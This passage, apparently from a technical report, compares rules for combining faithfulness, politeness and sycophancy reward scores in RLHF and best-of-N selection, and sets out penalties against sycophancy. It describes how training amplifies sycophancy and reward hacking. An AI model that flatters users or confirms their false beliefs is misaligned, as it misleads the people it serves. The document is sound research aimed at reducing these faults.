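| Reply | Faithfulness | Politeness | Sycophancy | Weighted sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
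| Blunt correction | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | **1.5** | −1.5 | 0.12 |
| Vague hedge | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | **0** | **0.19** |
| Warm agreement | −2 | 3 | 2 | −1.0 | −2 | 0.01 |

The blunt correction scores highest under the weighted-sum rule from the start of the report. If the politeness gaps were still 3.5 times too large, the warm agreement would win with 6.5 points and the blunt correction would come last.

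A weighted sum is easy to explain because the trade-off between any two scores is the same at every level. With equal weights, one extra point of politeness always makes up for one lost point of faithfulness. The main weakness of this rule is that enough politeness can make up for any error. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, add that a sum keeps rewarding improvements in a quality that is already satisfactory. A weighted sum also can't select some replies, whatever the weights.

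To fix this, they transform each score before adding it. Below a threshold τ, the score becomes b × (score − τ), where b is a penalty factor. Above τ, the version that worked best uses ln(score − τ + 1), which rises ever more slowly. With b = 2 and τ = 0, a score of −1 becomes −2 and a score of 3 becomes 1.39.

They trained Gemma 2B with this transform on the harmlessness reward and left the helpfulness reward unchanged. When ties were excluded, an automatic judge preferred its replies to those of a model trained on the plain sum 75% of the time for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness. They chose the threshold of zero by searching over a few settings. Zero has no fixed meaning on Bradley–Terry scores, so a builder should centre the scores first.

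### The minimum and the product

The minimum scores a reply by its weakest quality:

combined score = min(faithfulness, politeness, −sycophancy)

No amount of courtesy can then hide an unfaithful claim. But the rule ignores the other two qualities completely, so a noisy head can decide the result whenever its score happens to be the lowest. A head with too wide a spread will also be lowest too often. A smooth minimum softens this by letting the other scores count a little:

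combined score = −(1/k) × ln(e^(−k × faithfulness) + e^(−k × politeness) + e^(k × sycophancy))

A large k brings the smooth minimum close to the true minimum. *C-MORAL* (2026), on designing molecules with language models, uses either a smooth minimum or a geometric mean, because models trained on an ordinary average maximised one easy property in ways that made another worse.

Evidence on how well the minimum works for text is indirect. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compared ways of combining scores for the steps of a mathematical solution. The mean did slightly better than the minimum, and both worked well. The case for the minimum is probably weaker for politeness, because a curt sentence rarely ruins a correct answer the way a single wrong step can ruin a proof.

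The product multiplies the scores, usually with the weights as exponents:

combined score = q₁^w₁ × q₂^w₂ × q₃^w₃

Each q must be positive, because two failing raw scores of −2 would multiply to +4. In the table, each gap therefore goes through the sigmoid before multiplication, with the sign reversed for sycophancy. A low value on any quality lowers the whole product, and a zero makes the product zero.

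*OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system that ranks recommendations, handles zeros with a floor. It rescales each score to run from 0 to 1 within a group, raises anything below the floor to the floor, and takes a weighted geometric mean. The size of the floor can change which reply ranks higher. With equal weights, a reply that is best on two qualities and worst on the third gets 0.37 with a floor of 0.05 and 0.46 with a floor of 0.1. A reply with 0.4 on all three qualities gets 0.4, so it beats the first reply with the lower floor and loses to it with the higher one.

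The vague hedge in the table ranks first under both the minimum and the product because all its scores are mediocre. This makes it more important how raters label hedges. If they count a withheld correction as sycophancy, the hedge's sycophancy gap might be 1.5 instead of 0. Its product then falls to 0.07, and the blunt correction ranks first.

### A threshold on one quality

A developer may want faithfulness to come first without exception. A strict order of priority, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls lexicographic, considers a lower-priority reward only when the higher-priority ones are tied. Continuous scores almost never tie, so politeness would almost never count. A threshold is more practical:

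choose the reply with the highest (w₂ × politeness − w₃ × sycophancy) among those with faithfulness ≥ t

In the example, a threshold of 1 leaves only the blunt correction. A threshold of 0 also admits the hedge, which then wins 0.5 to 0. If no reply passes, the system needs a fallback, such as sampling more replies or returning the most faithful one.

For training, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, give the model the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold. They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model with one reward for correct mathematics and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The model kept maximising the length reward, the easier of the two, when they cut its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, and the share of overlong answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, changed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

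Making the length reward conditional on a correct answer had a much larger effect. With the GDPO training method, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the weight also had a more predictable effect once the reward was conditional. Politeness could be the easy reward in a three-head system, since adding thanks takes less skill than reading a source correctly.

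Copying the formula directly would introduce a bug, because the original rewards were 0 or 1 but a centred politeness score can be negative. An unfaithful reply would get 0 for politeness while a blunt, faithful one could get −1.5, so failing the faithfulness threshold would raise the politeness score. Passing politeness through the sigmoid first prevents this.

A threshold also turns small errors into large ones, because a reply just below it loses its whole score. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) compares ways of adding up the criteria in a grading rubric. With Mistral 7B, the binary method ranked 74% of pairs correctly and the probability-based method 93%. With a stronger 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 91% and 97%. It is therefore best to use a threshold only for the one quality that needs it. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference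 and Rubric Rewards* (2026) takes a similar approach for images, combining separately normalised rewards with a veto against reward hacking.

### Constraints with an adjustable penalty

A developer who can't name an exchange rate may still be able to name an acceptable level of sycophancy. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, built a training method on this idea, with helpfulness as the reward and harmfulness as the cost. Applied to the three heads, it would be

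maximise average (w₁ × faithfulness + w₂ × politeness), subject to average sycophancy ≤ limit

The method turns the limit into a penalty. At each step it trains the policy on

reward − λ × cost

and then adjusts λ, called the Lagrange multiplier. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises. If it is below, λ falls, but never below zero. The policy always trains on a weighted sum, but the developer sets the limit and the training process finds the weight. (This λ has nothing to do with the loss weights used to train the heads.)

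A limit requires a meaningful zero, so annotators also labelled each reply as harmful or harmless. The cost model's loss adds −ln σ(s × cost) for each reply to the usual pairwise term, where s is +1 for a harmful reply and −1 for a harmless one. This pushes harmful replies above zero and harmless ones below it. A sycophancy head could learn a zero in the same way, from yes-or-no labels for whether a reply moves further towards the user's view than the evidence justifies, and a faithfulness head could learn a threshold similarly.

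Dai and colleagues compared their adjustable penalty with seven fixed penalties from 0.01 to 100. The extreme values improved one quality at the expense of the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adjustable penalty, according to GPT-4's judgements. Over three rounds of training with new data, the share of harmful replies on their test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, although the new data and adversarial prompts also contributed.

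The method is weak because it limits only the average cost. Nine replies with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +9 meet a limit of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) summarises later variants that replace the average with a high-confidence guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of costs. That paper's own method leaves the language model frozen and applies the trade-off during text generation. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

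Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used constraints to prevent reward hacking in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for similarity to a reference reply and another for matching its intent. When they maximised either reward alone, a separate evaluation score rose to a turning point, which they called the proxy point, and then fell. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best pair of stopping points differed from the proxy points found separately.

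Their most successful version held both rewards at these points while keeping the policy as close as possible to the starting model. It beat fixed weights chosen from ten trial runs and remained more stable when training ran three times as long. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower made the results worse. This suggests rewarding politeness only up to a level that users find courteous. But finding that level takes repeated checks against a trusted measure of quality, and this experiment used automatic text metrics instead of human ratings for those checks.

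### The log-sigmoid rule

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a combining rule from a stated goal, which is that replies should be good on every quality. They count a reply as good on a quality if raters would prefer it to a chosen reference reply. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of this is σ(score − reference score). If the judgements on different qualities are independent for any given prompt and reply, the probability that the reply is good on all of them is the product of the separate probabilities. The combined score is the logarithm of that product:

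combined score = ln σ(F − F_ref) + ln σ(P − P_ref) + ln σ(S_ref − S)

F, P and S are the faithfulness, politeness and sycophancy scores. The sycophancy difference is reversed because less sycophancy is better. Subtracting the reference score also removes each prompt's unknown offset.

Suppose one reply has gaps of 3 and −1 over the reference on two qualities, and another has gaps of 1 and 1. Both add up to 2. After the transform they separate:

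| Gaps over the reference | Plain sum | Sum after the transform | Probability of being good on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −1 | 2 | −0.05 − 1.31 = −1.36 | 26% |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | −0.31 − 0.31 = −0.63 | 53% |

The balanced reply wins because the transform flattens out above the reference. A small gain counts about 20 times as much for a reply 3 points below the reference as for one 3 points above it. This also limits reward hacking, since raising an already high score adds almost nothing to the reward.

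In best-of-N, summing the log-sigmoids ranks replies exactly as multiplying the sigmoids does, so it also overrates vague hedges. The logarithm matters in reinforcement learning, where training multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(score/β). With the logarithm, that multiplier equals the probability that the reply is good on everything, raised to the power 1/β.

The reference replies replace the weights. If the politeness reference is low, most replies already count as polite enough, so selection depends mainly on the other qualities. In their experiments with single rewards, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 replies per prompt and used an estimate of the 85th-percentile score. When combining the two rewards in best-of-N, they used the median for both. A builder who already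 has 16 candidates can use each head's median score across them as the reference.

They tested the rule with N up to 191 and with reinforcement learning, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A reply won if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities. The rule did better than the best of nine fixed weights at comparable distances from the starting model, even when the policy had moved too little for much reward hacking. This suggests that favoring balance helped by itself. But this measure of success closely matches the rule's own goal. A developer who would accept some bluntness in exchange for accuracy might judge the results differently.

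Both parts of the transform, centring and the log-sigmoid, are necessary. Centring alone did not change the results of reinforcement learning, and the log-sigmoid without centring gave worse results than the raw reward.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later reported less favourable results in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained Gemma2-2B on a single reward with several transforms and measured how often a language-model judge preferred the trained model to the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, correcting for length.

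| Reward during training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | 47.6% |
| Min–max scaling | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the centred score | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid avoided a collapse but still left the model slightly worse than before training. The plain sigmoid keeps rewards between 0 and 1, whereas the log-sigmoid has no lower limit, and Fu and colleagues argue that large rewards destabilise this kind of training. The test used only one reward, so it is evidence about reward hacking and stability but doesn't show which transform best combines several qualities. A sum of plain sigmoids would barely distinguish a bad failure from a terrible one, because the sigmoid also flattens at low scores.

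The log-sigmoid rule also doesn't remove the imbalance in rater agreement. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the blunt correction to the reference on faithfulness, but only 5% prefer it on politeness. For the warm agreement, the figures are 30% on faithfulness and 95% on politeness. The probability of being good on both is then 3.5% for the blunt correction and 28.5% for the warm agreement. Dividing the gaps by a typical gap would help, but the scores would no longer correspond to probabilities. The builder can instead lower the politeness reference.

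The independence assumption also needs care. Warm agreement with a wrong figure is both unfaithful and sycophantic, and the rule penalises it in full for each, as if they were separate failures. A rater who misses the error will misjudge both faithfulness and sycophancy.

### Which rule suits which requirement

| Requirement | Rule | What the builder needs |
|---|---|---|
| Known exchange rates between qualities | Weighted sum | A fixed typical gap for each head |
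| No serious failure on any quality | Log-sigmoid | Calibrated heads and a reference score for each prompt |
| Only the weakest quality matters | Minimum | Equally reliable heads on the same scale |
| No reply below a set level of faithfulness | Threshold, then a weighted sum of the rest | Yes-or-no faithfulness labels and a fallback |
| A limit on a policy's average sycophancy | Constraint with an adjustable penalty | Yes-or-no sycophancy labels and reinforcement learning |

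For summaries of medical sources, a faithfulness threshold followed by a weighted sum is a good first choice, because its decisions are easy to explain and it rejects any polite falsehood that the faithfulness head detects. The threshold won't exclude a vague hedge, so the sycophancy labels must count withheld corrections as sycophancy. For casual advice, where there may be no source to check, the log-sigmoid rule is worth comparing with a weighted sum on the same candidates. The difference may be small, as it was in MORLAIF, an experiment with separate reward models in which several combining rules performed similarly.

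## Choosing the weights and the size of the sycophancy penalty

Once the scores are on one scale and a combining rule is chosen, the weights determine which reply ranks first. In the previous section's example, the blunt correction ranked first under a weighted sum with equal weights. The table keeps the weights on faithfulness and politeness at 1 and changes only w₃, the weight on sycophancy.

| w₃ | Blunt correction | Vague hedge | Warm agreement | Winner |
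|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 | Blunt correction |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0 | Vague hedge |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Tie |
| −0.2 | −0.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | Warm agreement |

The weights in the last row reward the policy for sycophancy. No developer would choose this on purpose, but a standard fitting method has produced a sycophancy weight with that sign.

### Setting the weights by hand

The most direct way to set the weights is for the developer to state how much politeness they would give up for a given gain in faithfulness. Asking for this in the abstract doesn't work well, since people's stated priorities are too coarse to predict their choices, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu found. Choosing between actual replies is easier. The developer takes a curt, accurate reply and a second reply that is one typical gap less faithful, then makes the second one more courteous until the two seem equally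 good. If that takes three typical gaps of politeness, then w₁ × 1 = w₂ × 3, and politeness gets a third of the weight of faithfulness. A similar comparison between politeness and sycophancy sets w₃.

Two such answers are enough for best-of-N, because multiplying all three weights by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. In reinforcement learning the overall size of the weights also matters, because doubling every weight has the same effect as halving the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

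Repeating the exercise on a dozen pairs is worthwhile, because the answer may be two gaps when the error is a date and ten when it is a dose. If so, no single rate describes what the developer wants, and a faithfulness threshold or separate weights for different kinds of prompt would fit better. Hand-set weights are easy for anyone to see and dispute. However, a rate that looks sensible on a dozen pairs may still produce a policy nobody wanted, and the developer can only discover this by checking the outcomes.

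Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, chose the weights of a five-part reward through ablations: they changed or removed parts, retrained and compared the results. On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the penalty for agreement and hedging raised their measure of those two faults from 0 to 0.287 and barely changed their other three measures. This suggests that the other four parts don't prevent these faults on their own. But removing the penalty compares its weight only with zero, and half the penalty might have worked as well.

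### Fitting the weights to overall preferences

A developer who distrusts their own exchange rates can take them from existing data. Logistic regression starts from pairs that raters have already compared for overall quality, computes the three score gaps for each pair, and finds the weights that make the raters' choices most probable under

P(A beats B) = σ(w₁ × faithfulness gap + w₂ × politeness gap − w₃ × sycophancy gap)

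This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the combined score in place of a single score. Fitting it takes seconds because there are only three numbers to find.

Williams (2024) used this method in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (MORLAIF). Williams divided quality into principles such as factuality, toxicity, empathy, conciseness and sycophancy. (The paper gives the number of principles as 12 but lists 13.) A language model wrote pairs of replies to prompts from HH-RLHF, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged every pair once for each principle. Williams then trained a separate preference model for each principle, usually as a LoRA adapter, and combined their scores into one reward for PPO training. The policies ranged from GPT-2 medium to a 7-billion-parameter Llama.

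The experiment compared seven rules for combining scores: a weighted sum with fitted weights, the minimum, a soft minimum, the median, a low quantile, the geometric mean, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the scores. The combined models predicted preferences better than a single preference model trained the usual way, but no rule clearly beat the others. When GPT-4-Turbo compared the GPT-2 medium policies that each rule produced, the differences were indistinguishable from noise.

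Splitting the judgement into principles mattered far more than the choice of rule for combining the scores. Combined preference models built on GPT-2 medium were slightly more accurate than a single preference model built on Llama 2 7B, which has about 20 times as many parameters. Crowdworkers preferred the version of Llama 2 7B trained with MORLAIF to the version trained with a single preference model by a large margin. But when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, the advantage shrank as the policy models got larger.

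The tie among the rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because in most ordinary pairs one reply is probably better on most principles, and any sensible rule will pick it. The rules disagree about replies with uneven scores, such as the warm agreement. These replies are rare in a general test set, but they are the main reason to build a three-head model.

In MORLAIF, sycophancy was the only principle with a negative fitted weight. A higher sycophancy score there means less sycophancy, the reverse of the convention here, so the negative weight lowered the reward for less sycophantic replies. The weight was negative because people had preferred the more sycophantic replies. In the formula above, w₃ would also be negative.

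A slight preference for sycophancy among raters is enough to do this. Suppose they pick the better reply 73% of the time when two replies differ only by one point of faithfulness or politeness, which gives each of those scores a weight of 1. If they pick the more sycophantic reply 55% of the time when two replies differ only by one point of sycophancy, then w₃ is −ln(0.55/0.45), or about −0.2. The last row of the opening table uses this weight, and the reply that confirms the wrong figure wins.

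Fitted weights reproduce the raters' bias, and the usual check can't detect it because it tests the weights against more choices by the same kind of rater. Williams notes that a developer can reset the sycophancy weight by hand without collecting new feedback, and that doing so slightly lowers measured performance. Selecting weights by accuracy on such data would therefore restore the bias. Some of the negative weight might reflect a harmless liking for courtesy, if GPT-3.5-Turbo mistook warmth for sycophancy. Even then, developers couldn't use ordinary preferences to decide how large the sycophancy penalty should be.

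Regression is more useful when it is fitted to better decisions. If people who have read the source pick the better reply in several hundred crossed pairs, the fitted weights summarise how they traded off faithfulness, politeness and sycophancy.

### Weights from rating entropy

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, derive weights from the spread of each head's ratings. They had Llama 3 70B rate the replies in about 70,000 preference pairs on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. For each rule they computed the entropy of the ratings, which is zero if every reply gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. The higher a rule's entropy, the worse it was at identifying the reply that people had preferred. The correlation was −0.84 on HH-RLHF and −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. ENCORE therefore gives head k the weight

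wₖ = e^(−Hₖ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(−Hⱼ/τ)

where H is the entropy and τ, set to 2 by default, controls how strongly entropy counts. A head that gives 90% of replies one rating and 10% another has an entropy of 0.33. A head that uses five ratings equally often has an entropy of 1.61. The first head then gets 1.9 times the weight of the second.

The extended version of the paper, *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), compares several ways of weighting the same ten heads. The figures are accuracies on the safety part of RewardBench and on Do Not Answer, one of the five tasks in that part.

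| Weights | All safety tasks | Do Not Answer |
|---|---|---|
| One rule picked at random | 76.4 | 66.4 |
| Random weights | 84.2 | 81.6 |
| Equal weights | 85.5 | 79.4 |
| Trained gating network | 86.0 | 77.2 |
| Entropy weights (ENCORE) | 88.5 | 91.9 |

ENCORE ranks first and needs no training beyond that of the heads, but nearly all of its lead comes from one task, Do Not Answer. On the other four tasks, it beat equal weights by at most 2 points.

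The theory behind ENCORE also covers fewer cases than its formula. Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent leaves a rule's weight near zero if the rule doesn't rate correct replies above incorrect ones. This applies only to uninformative ratings, but ratings can be spread out and still be informative. A politeness head could rank every pair correctly while using all five ratings equally often, and ENCORE would still cut its weight.

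The reverse error is more worrying for sycophancy. If the policy seldom flatters anyone, most replies get the lowest sycophancy rating, so the head has low entropy and receives a high weight whether or not it rates the rest correctly. A head that gave every reply the same rating would get the largest weight but have no effect on the ranking. Li and colleagues think a capable model is unlikely to give constant ratings, and add that such ratings could reflect genuine confidence.

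This kind of entropy is also difficult to use with Bradley–Terry heads. Their scores are continuous, so the builder must first sort them into bins, and the bin width changes the result. When Li and colleagues estimated a continuous version of entropy instead, the correlation on PKU-SafeRLHF weakened from −0.96 to −0.76. They also measured accuracy as agreement with overall preferences, the standard that gave Williams a negative weight. Entropy is at best a proxy for a head's reliability, which a builder with crossed pairs can measure directly.

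### Weights that change with the prompt

A gating network sets the weights separately for each prompt, instead of using the same fixed weights for a medical summary and a birthday message. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* describes the one in ArmoRM, a small network with three hidden layers. Its input is the backbone's internal state at the end of the prompt, and its output is one weight for each of the 19 heads. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The researchers froze the backbone and the heads and trained only the gate, using the Bradley–Terry loss on overall preferences from ten datasets.

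Because the gate takes only the prompt as input, it applies the same weights to every candidate reply, and a reply's politeness can't reduce the weight given to its mistakes.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its backbone. Accuracy rose most on reasoning (86.4 to 97.3) and difficult chat comparisons (65.1 to 76.8), but fell on easier chat (99.4 to 96.9). The two models differ in their heads, training data and gating, so these results don't show how much the gate contributed. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, where only the weights differ, a gate of the same design scored half a point higher than equal weights.

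The raters' bias is harder to see in the gate than in a regression. The gate's weight on the sycophancy score can't go below zero, so if the builder reverses the score's sign, a positive weight penalizes sycophancy and a zero weight removes the penalty. But if the raters liked replies that agreed with users' mistaken beliefs, training would push the weight towards zero on the prompts where users voice those beliefs. If the builder forgets to reverse the sign, any positive weight rewards sycophancy, and the gate can't penalize it.

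Handwritten rules avoid this and are easier to inspect. For example, the builder can raise the faithfulness weight for prompts about medicine and set it to zero for prompts that have no source. A trained gate makes more sense with 19 heads than with three.

### Why optimisation raises sycophancy

None of these methods gives the size of penalty that would keep training from making a policy more sycophantic than it was at the start. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive one in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Their β is the reciprocal of the drift-penalty constant that the first section called β, so a larger β here means stronger optimisation.

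Their argument starts from a prompt in which the user holds a false belief. The starting model agrees with it with probability p and corrects it otherwise. As in the first section, ideal training multiplies each reply's probability by an exponential of its reward, here e^(β × reward). Let m₁ be the average of e^(β × reward) over the agreeing replies, and m₀ the average over the correcting ones. After training,

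share of agreement = p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

which is higher than p exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Put more generally, training increases any behaviour that covaries with e^(β × reward) among the starting model's replies. For best-of-N, the condition is the same except that a power of each reply's rank by reward replaces the exponential.

With p = 30%, m₁ = 3 and m₀ = 2, the share is 0.9 / (0.9 + 1.4), so agreement rises from 30% to 39%. If the model is already sure of the facts and agreement starts at 1%, the same rewards raise it only to 1.5%.

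Under weak optimisation, the comparison between m₁ and m₀ depends on which group has the higher average reward, but under strong optimisation a few outstanding replies can decide it. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and 5% score 5. Agreeing replies have the higher average, and at β = 0.1 agreement increases, because m₁ is 1.11 and m₀ is 1.03. At β = 1, m₁ is 2.7 but m₀ is 8.4, so agreement falls. In other cases, agreement can fall under weak optimisation and increase under strong optimisation, so a penalty measured at one strength may be wrong at another.

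The tilt towards agreement comes from the raters. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes their choices correctly, the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting replies equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the tilt is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because someone who holds a false belief will like to see it confirmed. They haven't tested this, but having other people rate the replies is a simple precaution.

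They tested how often reward models favor replies that agree with the user. They took factual questions from SycophancyEval, a public benchmark, in which the user either suggests an answer or challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three open reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the replies. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the replies written to support the user had the higher average score.

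Next they applied best-of-N to replies from a separate model. Sycophancy rose with N on the prompts with a tilt towards agreement and, as the theory predicts, fell on the others.

The 30–40% figure is approximate, because the two sets of instructions may have changed the style of the replies as well as their content, and the researchers didn't control for length. Part of the apparent preference for sycophantic replies could be a preference for an encouraging tone. This objection applies less to the best-of-N result, which used replies written without those instructions. The reward models were much smaller than many that developers use. Still, a reward model that favours correction on most prompts can make a policy more sycophantic on the rest.

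### The smallest penalty that cancels the increase

Subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing reply multiplies m₁ by e^(−βλ) and leaves m₀ unchanged. The share of agreement returns to its starting value when the two become equal:

m₁ × e^(−βλ) = m₀

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is already smaller than m₀, the penalty is zero. In the example, with β = 1, λ is ln(3/2), or 0.405, which reduces m₁ from 3 to 2 and brings agreement back from 39% to 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting model does, this penalty gives the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would have produced.

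The smallest sufficient penalty may still be far too small for the product. A medical chatbot that confirms 30% of its users' false beliefs is a bad chatbot, wherever it started. The same algebra gives the penalty needed to reach any target share q:

λ = (1/β) × [ln(m₁/m₀) + ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))]

To bring agreement down to 5%, λ has to be 2.5, about six times as large.

To use the formula with three heads, the builder samples the starting model's replies to prompts with known false beliefs, computes each reply's combined score without the sycophancy term, and averages e^(β × score) over the agreeing and the correcting replies. The formula then gives λ, a fixed penalty for each agreeing reply. Because w₃ multiplies the sycophancy score, the builder divides λ by the gap in that score between agreeing and correcting replies. If agreeing replies score about 2 points higher, w₃ should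 be about λ/2, or 0.2 for the smaller penalty and 1.25 for the larger.

These averages become unreliable when optimisation is strong. At β = 10, a reply that scores one point above the rest counts about 22,000 times as much as each of the others, and a sample of 64 may not contain it. Computing a separate λ for every prompt would also take a lot of compute, and the values might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore suggest one shared λ that keeps average agreement across all false-belief prompts at its starting level.

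Cancelling the tilt in the reward may not remove every incentive to flatter. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), a theoretical paper, considers a company that wants its model to look reliable and users who check surprising answers more often than expected ones. If the company advertises high enough precision, the model does best by shading its answers towards what users already believe, even though nobody rewards agreement. The formula for λ does not account for this incentive.

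### The earlier experiment with a linear probe

Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty. They cite an earlier experiment as support for the general approach. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a single linear layer, called a probe, to recognise sycophancy from the internal state of an existing reward model. They used about 400 labelled examples. The probe is in effect a sycophancy head on a frozen backbone, and they subtracted its score from the original reward:

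new reward = reward − λ × probe score

One method is to choose λ so that the penalty's standard deviation is, on average, 0.75 times the reward's, measured over 32 comments that a language model writes for each poem in a calibration set. If the reward's standard deviation is 2 and the probe's is 4, λ is 0.375. This gives the penalty less weight than the original reward, but λ doesn't depend on how much sycophancy the reward model causes.

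In the test, a user asked for comments on a poem and either said they liked it, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged whether the comments were more positive when the user stated an opinion than when they gave none. The positivity gap is the rate of more positive comments when the user liked the poem minus the rate when they disliked it, and it should be near zero for a model that ignores the user's taste. For Starling-LM, one of the models tested, the rates were 70% and 7%.

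Ordinary best-of-N selection with UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, widened the gap as N rose to 32, but selection with the penalty narrowed it. The exception was Starling-RM, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on synthetic preferences. Selecting with it reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further. If this tilt against sycophancy also held for false beliefs, Shapira and colleagues' formula would set the model's penalty to zero, so it makes sense to measure the tilt before correcting it.

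The experiment shows that a linear penalty that takes little compute can reverse the direction in which selection pushes a policy. It covers one task and has no reported measure of whether the comments became less useful, so the penalty's drawbacks remain unknown.

### Counting one fault twice

A weighted sum, like the log-sigmoid rule, penalizes a reply twice for confirming a user's false belief. In this invented example, both weights are 1, and the losses are measured relative to a courteous correction.

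| Fault | Faithfulness lost | Sycophancy added | Cost if both count | Cost if only the larger counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure that the user didn't suggest | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Right figure with unearned praise | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong figure that the user suggested | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

A penalty of 5 may be what the developer wants. Confirming someone's error is arguably worse than making a new one, because the user becomes more certain of it. But the developer should choose that penalty deliberately rather than get it as a side effect of two overlapping heads. The overlap also makes scoring errors worse, because a correct reply receives both penalties when both heads misread the source.

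Lowering w₃ doesn't solve the problem, because it makes unearned praise cheaper too. Nor does removing the correlation between two scores. ArmoRM's designers did this for verbosity by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score from each head, sized to bring the correlation to zero on a reference dataset. Applied to politeness and sycophancy with a multiple of 0.6, the method would give

w₂ × (politeness − 0.6 × sycophancy) − w₃ × sycophancy = w₂ × politeness − (w₃ + 0.6 × w₂) × sycophancy

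which is the old weighted sum with a bigger sycophancy penalty. Any linear correction of this kind only moves the weights around. To price false agreement separately from its two ingredients, the rule needs a term for the overlap. The simplest version charges only the larger of the two penalties, as in the last column, though a reply that is already unfaithful can then add some flattery for free.

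A reward can unintentionally count the same thing twice. On factual prompts, the reward that Mohsin and colleagues designed has one term for following the evidence and another for factual correctness, but both use the same formula, so its effective weight is the sum of the two weights. Removing the first term lowered their measure of faithfulness to the evidence from 0.182 to 0.093, while removing the second lowered it only to 0.152. They argue that this shows the terms play different roles, but two copies of one term with unequal weights would produce the same pattern, especially since the second copy applies only to mathematics and physics.

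### Penalising agreement when the user is right

A penalty on all agreement is worse than one that counts a fault twice, because it punishes correct replies. Suppose the user is right, the starting model agrees 90% of the time, and the reward favours neither agreement nor disagreement. With β = 1, the small penalty of 0.405 would reduce agreement to 86%. The larger penalty of 2.5, which reduced agreement with false beliefs to 5%, would reduce agreement with true ones to 42%.

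For this reason, Shapira and colleagues switch the penalty on only when the user's belief is false:

corrected reward = reward − λ × agreement × (1 if the belief is false, otherwise 0)

During training, the builder can supply the last factor because they wrote the prompts and know which beliefs are false. In live best-of-N selection, nobody has that information, so the sycophancy head has to estimate the factor from the evidence in the prompt. The restriction also exempts unearned praise for users who happen to be right, so praise needs its own penalty.

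Papadatos and Freedman ran into the problem when they trained their probe only on opinion questions, and it gave any agreement a positive sycophancy score. They added questions with known answers and labelled a reply as sycophantic only if both the user and the model were wrong. If the user is right and the model is wrong, they label the reply "just wrong". In an example from Vennemeyer and colleagues, the user correctly believes that 18 − 12 is 6 and the model answers 5. An unrestricted penalty would give this reply an advantage over the correct one because it disagrees with the user.

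The reward that Mohsin and colleagues used has a milder form of the same flaw. Its agreement penalty applies to any reply that supports the user's stated opinion, even when the evidence in the prompt also supports that opinion. Other terms reward the reply in that case, so the net effect depends on the weights.

The risk extends beyond badly written formulas. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested how often models change their answer when the user, or a source described as reliable, asserts a different one. The assertion was correct in half of the questions. Claude Opus 5 looks far better than Claude Sonnet 5 if only the user's assertions are counted, since it adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Sonnet did so 78% of the time. But Opus also adopted the reliable source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

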